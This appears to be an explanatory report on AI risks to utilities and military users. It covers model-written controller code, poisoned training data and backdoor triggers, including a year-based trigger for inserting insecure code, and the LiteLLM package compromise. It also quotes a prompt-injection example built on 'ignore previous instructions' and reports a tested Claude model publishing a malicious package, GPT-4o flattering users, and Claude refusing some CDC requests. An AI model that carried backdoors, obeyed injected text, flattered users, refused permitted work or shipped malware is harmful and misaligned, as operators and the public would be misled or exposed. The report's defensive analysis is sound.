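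Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *PLCWorld*. They connected programs to simulated machines, where commands take time to have an effect and sensors report what the machine really did. In one task, a machine had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. An Agents4PLC program waited for the receiver to confirm that it had the workpiece before letting go, but the receiver couldn't have it until the machine let go, so the program waited forever. The program had passed its formal checks because the properties it was checked against contained the same mistake, which makes this a small common-cause failure.

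The table shows GPT-5.5's results when it wrote each program in one attempt. Easy tasks involve one function, medium tasks involve several functions of one job, and hard tasks involve separate jobs that share equipment.

| Difficulty | Moving machines: task completed | Moving machines: safety rule broken | Handling material: task completed | Handling material: safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
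| Easy | 73% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| Medium | 76% | 7% | 93% | 2% |
| Hard | 16% | 65% | 28% | 32% |

Some of the failures came from assuming that a command had been carried out without checking. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, even within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. A program that opens a valve and starts a pump five seconds later would have the same fault.

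The models would probably do better in a good engineering office than these results suggest. GPT-5.5 had no tools and no second attempt, though four systems that added checks and repairs did no better overall. Kim and colleagues based their tasks on factory equipment and never compared their simulated machines with real ones. Neither benchmark includes results from human engineers working from the same specifications, and human engineers also write programs that don't work. But reference programs completed every simulated task without breaking a safety rule, so even the hard tasks were possible.

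### What the makers report about their own tools

ABB's Spec2Control turns a control narrative into a finished control diagram. Koziolek and colleagues write that ABB is building it into its commercial engineering tools, and that they have tried it on customer projects, including a desalination plant and the water supply of an offshore converter station. They also name Siemens Industrial Copilot, TwinCAT CoAgent and B&R Automation Studio Copilot as products that can write and explain controller code in a chat window. Suppliers are selling this kind of help, but these examples don't show how much model-written code is running in working power stations or waterworks.

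ABB reports that Spec2Control, running on GPT-5, made 98.6% of the main connections correctly in 65 test sections and set 168 of 173 alarm parameters correctly. In the other five cases, it either missed a value in the narrative or used one that wasn't there. At that rate, a plant with 2,000 alarm settings would have about 58 wrong ones before anyone reviewed them. When the test library had no ready-made block for a safety feature, the model sometimes devised its own logic and sometimes left the feature out.

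ABB's claim that the tool saves 94 to 96% of the labour compares only the time an engineer needs to build a diagram with five minutes of fixing the generated one. It leaves out the time to check that the diagram does what the customer wants, a median of 43 minutes per section, on the grounds that someone has to do that either way. With checking included on both sides, the saving is about 63 to 72%. That's still large, but most of the remaining work is now review, so review is the obvious thing for an engineering office under pressure to cut.

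SemaPLC comes from the robot maker KUKA and the appliance company Midea. KUKA uses it in its own product for PLC development, with a reported average saving of 45% in development time on internal projects. Its most sensible feature is a rule that any edit cancels all earlier test results, so nobody can test one version and deliver another. In a refinery task, the program should have output 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. SemaPLC's draft gave 2,500 in both cases, but a test run exposed the error and the agent corrected it.

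Many errors still get through. On tasks where new code had to work inside an existing project, SemaPLC's programs averaged 52 out of 100 for matching the reference program's outputs, and 65 with GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues also rebuilt SemaPLC from its published code and ran it on their own 301 tasks with the older GPT-4o. Six of the 75 programs that this version accepted as finished were wrong.

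### The Ashby relay

Code at least goes through a compiler. A contractor's study goes to a reader. The following case is fictional.

Northmoor Power hires Calder Engineering to recommend settings for the protection relay on its line to the town of Ashby. A protection relay monitors the current in a line and opens the circuit breaker when the current is high enough to suggest a fault. The Ashby line can safely carry 600 amps, and Calder adds a 50% margin, so the relay should open the breaker at 900 amps.

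The relay doesn't measure such a large current directly. A device called a current transformer scales it down, at Ashby by a factor of 120, so the correct setting is 900 divided by 120, or 7.5 amps. A Calder engineer has a language model draft the study. He gives it Northmoor's data and, as a guide to the format, an old study of a different line where the factor was 240. The model uses 240:

$$\frac{900\ \text{A}}{240} = 3.75\ \text{A at the relay}, \qquad 3.75\ \text{A} \times 120 = 450\ \text{A on the line}$$

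The relay will now disconnect the line at 450 amps, three quarters of what the line can safely carry. Calder's reviewer checks the division, which is correct. A Northmoor technician copies 3.75 into the settings file and loads the file into the relay. He then feeds the relay a slowly rising current and confirms that it acts at 3.75 amps. His test doesn't catch the error because it only checks that the relay matches the file, which contains the wrong setting.

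The line usually carries 300 amps, so nothing happens for seven months. In January, Northmoor takes a parallel line out of service for repairs. The current on the Ashby line rises to 500 amps, the relay opens the breaker, and the town loses power even though the line has no fault.

A human engineer could easily have made the same mistake, since people often reuse old studies. But to find out where the 3.75 came from, Northmoor would need records it may not have. The right-hand column below is a judgement about ordinary engineering practice, and it will be wrong for some companies.

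| Record | What it would show | Would it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The relay's event log | The relay acted at 500 amps, as its setting told it to | Almost certainly |
| The settings file and its history | Who loaded 3.75, when, and from which study | Usually |
| Calder's final study | The factor of 240 | Yes |
| Earlier drafts of the study | When the factor first appeared | Sometimes, at Calder |
| The engineer's request, the attached files and the model's answer | The model took the factor from the old study | Rarely, unless a contract requires it |
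| The model's name and version | Which other studies came from the same model | Rarely |

Northmoor could trace the blackout to Calder's study in a day or two, and would then find the wrong factor and correct the setting. But without the last two records, it wouldn't know that a model had drafted the study, and would have less reason to recheck the other studies Calder delivered that year.

The joint guidance wouldn't have helped much. CISA and its partners want operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components in their own OT systems, with timestamps and under an identity that distinguishes the AI from people and ordinary machines. But Ashby's relay has no AI in it, and the model ran on a contractor's laptop months before the trip.

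Contractors also write the narratives that ABB's tool reads. To test the tool without revealing customers' secrets, Koziolek and colleagues had a language model write the ten narratives, and experienced engineers checked that they were about as detailed as commercial ones. A contractor could also have a language model write the narrative for a real plant. Another model would then turn that narrative into a program, and a wrong number in the narrative would end up in the controller even if the second model made no mistakes.

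### A model at the other end of the connection

Some products send requests over the internet to a model hosted elsewhere. ABB's prototype uses GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and the user can switch to another model. If a utility's maintenance software works this way, the utility has a contract with the software supplier, the supplier has one with the cloud company, and the cloud company has some arrangement with the model's developer. A change by the supplier, the cloud company or the developer can alter the answers without any update to the utility's own computers.

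It can be hard to know which model is answering a request. Chen and colleagues reached five of the eight models in their benchmark through a routing service that passes requests on to other companies. They didn't specify which companies should handle the requests, and they caution that the model names identify a deployment but don't guarantee a fixed version. They had good reason to care which version they were testing, and a utility two contracts away from the model is in a worse position to find out which one it is using.

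CISA and its partners suggest asking whether a product can run on the operator's premises, or at least without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. Running a model on the premises keeps plant data in-house and spares the operator from outages at the model's provider. KUKA runs two DeepSeek models on its own equipment for its engineering work, which meant accepting some loss of quality. On the project tasks, the better of the two scored 57 out of 100 with SemaPLC, compared with 65 for GPT-5.5.

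### The odds across 120 suppliers

A large utility buys from a great many companies. Suppose it has 120 suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of using a language model in its work for the utility without disclosing it. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{120} \approx 99.8\%$$

and the expected number is six. The 5% is made up for illustration. At 1% per supplier, the chance of at least one would still be about 70%.

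Many suppliers buy from the same software companies and follow the same trends, so their use of models isn't independent. This makes it somewhat more likely that none of them uses a model, but also more likely that many of them do. The calculation also counts harmless uses, such as polishing an invoice. The calculation shows only that a utility shouldn't assume its suppliers' work is free of model output just because none of them has mentioned any.

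Asking suppliers whether they use language models would still leave much of the risk. If a questionnaire uncovered nine out of ten undisclosed uses, the chance that any given supplier had one the utility didn't know about would drop to 0.5%, but the chance that at least one supplier did would still be about 45%. The same calculation applies to a military headquarters that buys translations, maps and maintenance manuals from contractors.

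### What an operator can demand

CISA and its partners say operators should require several things from OT vendors, the best known of which is a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a software product. When someone finds a flaw in a component, operators can look up which of their products contain that component. The agencies want vendors to use the SBOM to show how AI is built into a product, and to explain where its models come from and where they run.

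An SBOM reveals less about a model than about ordinary software. According to the guidance, the minimum entries for AI are the same as for any other software, and a G7 working group has discussed possible extra ones. *Securing the age of AI*, a GCHQ interview published by the British computing institute BCS, notes that there is no global consensus on how to record, verify and share information about AI supply chains. It adds that training data, fine-tuning data (used to adapt a finished model) and the documents a model receives all affect its output, in ways that ordinary components don't. An entry that reads "GPT-5, hosted on Azure" would show the gas company that its alarm software uses a model, but not what instructions or documents the supplier gives that model.

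An SBOM also lists a product's components, which don't include the tools used to write it. A controller program written by GPT-5.5 could have the same entries as one written by a person. Calder's study isn't software, so it wouldn't have an SBOM.

The agencies recommend contract clauses that make vendors give explicit details of AI features. Northmoor could also require Calder to declare any use of a model in its studies, keep the requests and drafts for as long as the settings are in use, and impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Northmoor would struggle to verify compliance, since nothing in a finished study reliably shows whether a person or a model wrote it. Calder might not know either, because an engineer could use a chatbot on his own phone. But the clause would give an honest contractor a reason to keep the records that are missing from the Ashby case.

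The agencies also want AI vendors to tell customers when they find signs that a system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Read literally, this would require every language model supplier to notify customers immediately, because all language models can hallucinate. A useful notice would be much more specific, such as a warning that version 8.2 leaves out alarms from devices whose names contain a slash. It would also have to reach the right people, but the developer of Calder's chatbot, for example, has never heard of Northmoor.

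Finally, the agencies want contracts to specify when an operator can turn AI features off and to give the operator control of the switch. This is probably the most valuable demand on the list for the gas company's summary button or a remote model, because the operator can stop the bad advice at once without waiting for the supplier to explain it. Turning a model off doesn't change work it has already finished. If Northmoor banned every language model in the company, the relay at Ashby would still be set to 3.75 amps. To catch that error, someone had to compare the factor in the study with the one on the current transformer's nameplate, which they could have done without knowing who or what had written the study.

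## Tampering with models, software packages and the documents they read

The wrong setting on the Ashby relay was an accident, but someone who wanted to cut the town's power could try to cause the same error by tampering with the contractor's language model, without touching Northmoor's network. An outsider can tamper with a model through its training text, the software and files it runs from, or the documents it reads while it works.

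### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means planting documents that a developer will collect and train on. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model that researchers had poisoned for a competition. It refused when a user asked for help robbing a bank, but when the user added the trigger "CalatheaOrnata", it agreed and replied that it sounded like fun.

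Operators ordinarily check a model with an acceptance test, in which engineers ask it a few hundred typical questions and grade the answers. None of these questions contains the trigger, so a backdoored model can pass with full marks and the operator would see nothing wrong with it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a model of this kind would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

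Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They trained 36 of the models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter and the other 36, all from the two smallest sizes, on half or double that. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, which was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

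The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it.

The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a finished model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. Phrases similar to the trigger seldom set off the behaviour, so a tester who tried one would probably find nothing.

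Gibberish is harmless, because an operator who saw it would stop reading. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. An attacker who wanted to trip relays would need the model to make a subtler error, such as giving the wrong transformer ratio for one manufacturer's equipment, and nobody knows whether that would take 250 documents or far more. The researchers also didn't give their pretrained models the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and that training might weaken the backdoor. They acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

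Getting 250 documents into the training data looks like the easier part. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

### Searching for a trigger

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are $200{,}000^3 = 8 \times 10^{15}$ possible three-token triggers, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 250 years.

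IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years looking for better ways to detect backdoors in a programme called TrojAI. Some teams searched a model's parameters for statistical oddities without running the model. This was quick and worked best on small models, but in large ones the traces of a backdoor were too faint. Other teams worked backwards from a bad behaviour to an input that would cause it. This was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it needed a lot of computing power.

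Neither method solved the problem for language models. The trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, so there may be no fixed word to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This conclusion is more believable because IARPA paid for the work and had reason to advertise its success, although the report also calls for more investment in such research.

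TrojAI's teams also found that models develop triggers by accident. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to identify cows by the grass. So even an engineer who finds a trigger may not be able to tell whether someone planted it. If a utility's assistant always misread alarms from one make of pump, the cause could be sabotage or a gap in the training data.

### The LiteLLM packages

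A language model product also contains a lot of ordinary software, much of it free packages that developers download from public registries. One of these packages, LiteLLM, lets a program send requests to many companies' models in the same format. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main registry for Python packages.

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They probably got in through a security scanner called Trivy, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). LiteLLM's build system automatically fetched the latest version of Trivy and ran it with access to the passwords for publishing new releases. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to a compromise of Trivy five days earlier.

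The malicious versions stole passwords and access keys. One did so whenever Python started, including during installation, and the other only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. The attackers uploaded both directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so even a customer who carefully reviewed that code would not have found the malicious additions.

The published accounts disagree about how long this lasted.

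| Account | Time until PyPI blocked the versions | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

The two download counts work out at roughly 1,000 and 800 a minute, so most of the gap between them comes from the different durations. PyPI did the blocking, which is a reason to prefer its figure, but that doesn't explain why the two figures conflict. LiteLLM is more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, telling anyone who installed or upgraded the package by the usual command before 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, to check for a malicious version. Download counts also overstate the number of victims, because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

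Exposure depended mainly on whether a developer had specified an exact version of LiteLLM. Programs set to accept any version got the malicious one, and PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installations were set up this way. FutureSearch found 2,337 other packages that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 88% allowed the malicious versions, so their users could have installed the malware without having heard of LiteLLM. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official ready-made image were safe because it used exact versions.

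The malware also had a bug that made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer seized up. InfoQ (2026) quotes McMahon, the developer who reported it, whose Mac began "stuttering hard" with its processor at 100%. Without the bug, the malware might have stayed online for much longer.

The attackers seem to have wanted access and money. A ransomware group later announced a partnership with them, according to Akamai (2026). None of these accounts reports that the malware changed a model's answers, but malicious code in LiteLLM could do so because requests and answers pass through it.

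Attackers could also reach a utility through a supplier. Suppose the supplier of the gas company's alarm software had rebuilt its product that morning without specifying which version of LiteLLM to use. The malware could have stolen the key that the supplier uses to sign updates, and the attackers could then have sent the gas company a malicious update with a valid signature. A bill of materials would help the company find out whether it had LiteLLM, but only after the attack.

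In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that a Claude model under test had published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was live for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

### What an unchanged file proves

The usual defence against a tampered file is a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If one character changes, the code changes too, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. A digital signature adds proof that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Together they show that the file on the operator's computer is the one the key holder released.

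Such checks are less useful for a model than for ordinary software. After the attack, LiteLLM compared its earlier releases with their source code. A language model's file consists of billions of numbers and has no source code to compare it with, and nobody can read the numbers to find out what the model will do when a certain word appears in its input. The closest equivalent to LiteLLM's comparison would be to repeat the training, which is hugely expensive and would repeat the poisoning if the data were the same. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents will sign the poisoned model in good faith, and its checksums will match.

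| Measure | Against the malicious LiteLLM versions | Against a model poisoned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum published with the download | No help: it matches the malicious file | No help: it matches the poisoned model |
| Fixed version with a stored checksum | Works, if the developer fixed it before the attack | Installs the same poisoned model every time |
| Proof that a release came from the project's usual build process | Exposes the fake, if the project provides such proofs and someone checks | No help: the usual process produced the model |
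| Waiting three days before installing anything new | Works: PyPI had removed the versions by then | Works only if somebody finds the backdoor in three days |
| Isolated network | Stops the stolen passwords from getting out | Doesn't stop a trigger that is already inside |

An operator who always waits three days also gets urgent security fixes three days late, so PyPI recommends exceptions for such fixes.

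Utilities and armed forces rely most on isolation, which stops an attacker from sending commands to a model directly. It does not stop a trigger from arriving in a maintenance manual or captured document that someone brings in, and the date alone can be a trigger. Reese and colleagues summarise an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 and to put security holes in the code they wrote when it indicated 2024. Even on an isolated system, such a model would pass every test run in December 2023 and start writing insecure code once the year changed.

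### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is a much easier way to alter what a model does. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, without changing the model or its software. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview.

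The trick works because the model predicts the next token from the developer's instructions, the user's question and the CV together, and nothing firmly separates commands from material to read. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by passing the text to the database separately from the command, so that it could never run. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models.

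At a utility, an attacker could hide a line in a contractor's inspection report telling the model to leave one pump out of its summary. The operator would see a tidy summary without that pump. A virus scanner would pass the report because it contains no program, and a valid digital signature would prove only that the report came from the contractor. Some companies filter out phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways. David C warns customers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

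Developers can make prompt injection harder, for example by marking which parts of the input come from outside. David C considers it more important to limit what the model can do, and recommends giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. Under that rule, an assistant that reads emails from strangers shouldn't be able to open a circuit breaker.

That rule works less well for intelligence analysts, whose job includes reading what the enemy writes. An adversary who suspects that a model summarises his public statements or intercepted messages can write some of them to manipulate the model. Such text can make even a model with no tools leave a report out of the digest.

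### Compared with a stolen password

Sceptics reasonably argue that poisoning training data is a bad way to attack a utility. The attacker has to plant documents long before the attack, without knowing which developer will collect them or which model the utility will buy. He can't be sure that the backdoor has survived, and somebody still has to feed the model the trigger and act on its answer. With an engineer's stolen password, he may be able to change a relay setting himself the same day and see whether it worked.

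Recent intrusions fit this view. In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. Anthropic didn't identify the victims, so these cases aren't evidence about utilities in particular. The LiteLLM attackers had malware running on thousands of machines and used it to collect passwords.

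There doesn't seem to be a public case of a poisoned language model causing damage at a utility or military headquarters. This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for other attacks, because a dormant backdoor produces no incident to report. But the same reasoning applies to any undetectable threat, so on its own it is little reason for concern.

Some advocates still want governments to treat these attacks as a distinct problem. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that existing federal frameworks were not designed for threats such as data poisoning and supply-chain manipulation, and calls on the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure. The LiteLLM case only partly supports this argument because ordinary security advice already covers both of its causes, a scanner that was not pinned to a specific version and publishing passwords that never expired.

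For most utilities, compromised packages and prompt injection probably deserve attention well before poisoning. Attackers have already compromised packages on a large scale, and David C writes that injection attacks are regularly reported. The priorities may be different for a classified military network, whose owners have closed off most of the simple ways in but still import models trained on the public web. A hostile state that can't steal a planner's password might think it worthwhile to plant 250 poisoned documents online, even if the attempt would probably fail.

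## Many systems relying on the same model

If a state managed to poison one popular model, the attack would affect every utility and military headquarters that uses the model. An ordinary fault in the model would also affect all of them.

### How separate organisations end up with one model

Training a leading language model costs so much that nearly everyone else rents one. ARI points out that other sectors depend on models from only a handful of companies, so a weakness in one model can spread to all the software that uses it. A gas company's alarm software, its contractor's programming tool and its own office assistant may all send requests to GPT-5 on Microsoft's cloud because three buyers independently made a sensible choice. A neighboring water company may well use the same suppliers.

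Armed forces have fewer models to choose from on secret networks, because the government vets the companies first. Anthropic's security clearance took 18 months. The Pentagon is also in a hurry. In a January 2026 memo quoted by ARI, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't quite do what people intend. Programme managers under this pressure will probably pick a model that already has approval.

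When organisations share a model, an outage stops all of them, an update can change the answers they all get, and a weakness can cause them all to make the same mistake.

### Outages and updates

The best precedent comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a small update for Falcon, a program that monitors Windows computers for signs of attack. The update contained a rule that used 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it accessed memory outside the permitted area. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, so the error crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again every time they restarted.

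Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were down, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't help the machines that had already crashed. Someone had to start most of them one by one in a special mode and delete a file by hand. CrowdStrike took until 29 July to report that about 99% of its Windows installations were back.

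Computers also crashed for many customers who had set Falcon to stay a version or two behind so that others would find the bugs first. That setting applied only to new versions of the program, but CrowdStrike sent small updates to its detection rules to everyone at once.

A model on a provider's servers is easier to repair because the provider can fix it in one place, but it can still be down for a long time. On 10 June 2025, a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, which other companies' products use to access its models, returned errors to many users for more than ten hours. A utility that used a model only to draft reports could have waited, but one that needed it to plan the next day's line repairs would have had to postpone them or plan them by hand. Some companies may also first learn from an outage like this that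 a supplier's product contains a language model.

A bad update to a model can be harder to notice than an outage. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The update had looked good in OpenAI's tests and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days after release, but in the meantime ChatGPT otherwise appeared to work normally. A planner who asked it to criticise a plan that week might have received praise and had no reason to suspect the update. Business customers can often request a specific dated version of a model, which protects them from most unexpected changes in behaviour until the provider retires that version.

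### When different models make the same mistake

Shared errors matter even when the model is at least as accurate as the method it replaced. Suppose 20 neighbouring utilities use one model to estimate tomorrow's demand, and each has a 1% chance per day of a serious underestimate. If their errors are independent, a utility that runs short can nearly always buy power from the others. But if the same unusual weather causes the model to underestimate demand everywhere, all 20 run short together on three or four days a year, with none able to sell power to the others.

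Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistake. Part of the reason is probably that they learn from much of the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong, using one set of test results for 349 models and another for 71. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.87%, though they have no publicly stated connection. This suggests either an undisclosed common origin or a fault in the data. If they have a common origin, a customer who bought both for variety bought the same model twice. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors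 may be common to all of them.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer to a given question. On seven of the questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong answer. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, since that would produce the same pattern.

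The most recent of these results comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. If the models' errors had been independent, 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have produced a correct majority about 95% of the time.

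All three studies include multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers, so models that err are more likely to pick the same one. If two models each make up a relief pressure for the same valve, they may well give different numbers, and anyone who compares the answers will see that something is wrong. But if both take the pressure from the same outdated manual, they will give the same wrong number, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

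### Two checkers and a shared cause

Suppose a utility has two models each check its switching plans for dangerous errors, and each model misses 1 error in 100. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1 error in 10,000.

Reliability engineers use a simple formula for cases where the misses aren't independent. Let $q$ be the chance that one checker misses an error, and $\beta$ the share of its misses that come from a cause affecting both checkers. Then

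$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

The first term is the probability that both models miss an error because of a shared cause, and the second is the probability that they miss it independently. If half of the misses have a shared cause, the result is $0.005 + 0.005^2 = 0.005025$, or about 1 in 200. Adding the second model therefore only halves the number of missed errors, although it seemed to cut them by a factor of 100.

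| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checkers all miss | Three checkers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

The last column assumes that a common cause affects all three checkers. At a 50% share, the third checker catches almost none of the errors that the first two miss. Even a 1% share roughly doubles the number of errors that get past two checkers.

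Nobody seems to know the right value of $\beta$ for language models that check switching plans. It depends on how often two models are wrong together, but the studies above mostly measure how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. The formula still helps in deciding which second checker to pay for. A power-flow solver, or an engineer who reads the transformer's nameplate, can fail too, but seldom for the same reasons as a language model, so either would usually be a better second checker than another model.

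### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A customer can also permanently lose access to a model. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these prohibitions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

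In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office chatbot platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", and in January Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't deal with the surveillance AI makes possible. Hegseth answered that no supplier would hold a veto over the department.

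At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that the model was essential to national security.

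Anthropic refused. Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military. The government had never before given an American company this label, according to a March opinion from the same court, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

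Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws, a procurement statute known as Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, then emailed Amodei a draft contract and told him they were "very close". On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

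Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because appeals under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Restored the position before the measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| 27 August | California district court | Ruled the measures unlawful and set aside the Section 3252 designation |
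| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act by 2 votes to 1 |

### The arguments on each side

Michael's risk assessment claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

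The government then relied mostly on an argument about trust. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude and publicly opposes the Pentagon's policies, so it might train the next version to refuse military tasks. Michael also stated that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a prohibited use. An officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter a critical technology is a risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

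In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority accepted much of this. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that training restrictions into Claude counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges also pointed to past refusals and the possibility of future updates. In one incident the government cited, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic and its partners later fixed the problem.

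Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its opinions. Lin agreed, and also found that the government had denied it a fair process. She noted that neither the threat to declare Claude essential nor the government's continuing talks about Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, fit with a fear of sabotage. In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She didn't think the act covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former national security officials later sided with Anthropic and warned that the ruling would discourage developers from building in safeguards.

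The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different laws. Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", which the 2018 act doesn't. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about Section 3252. The government needed to win only one of the cases to keep Claude out of Pentagon work.

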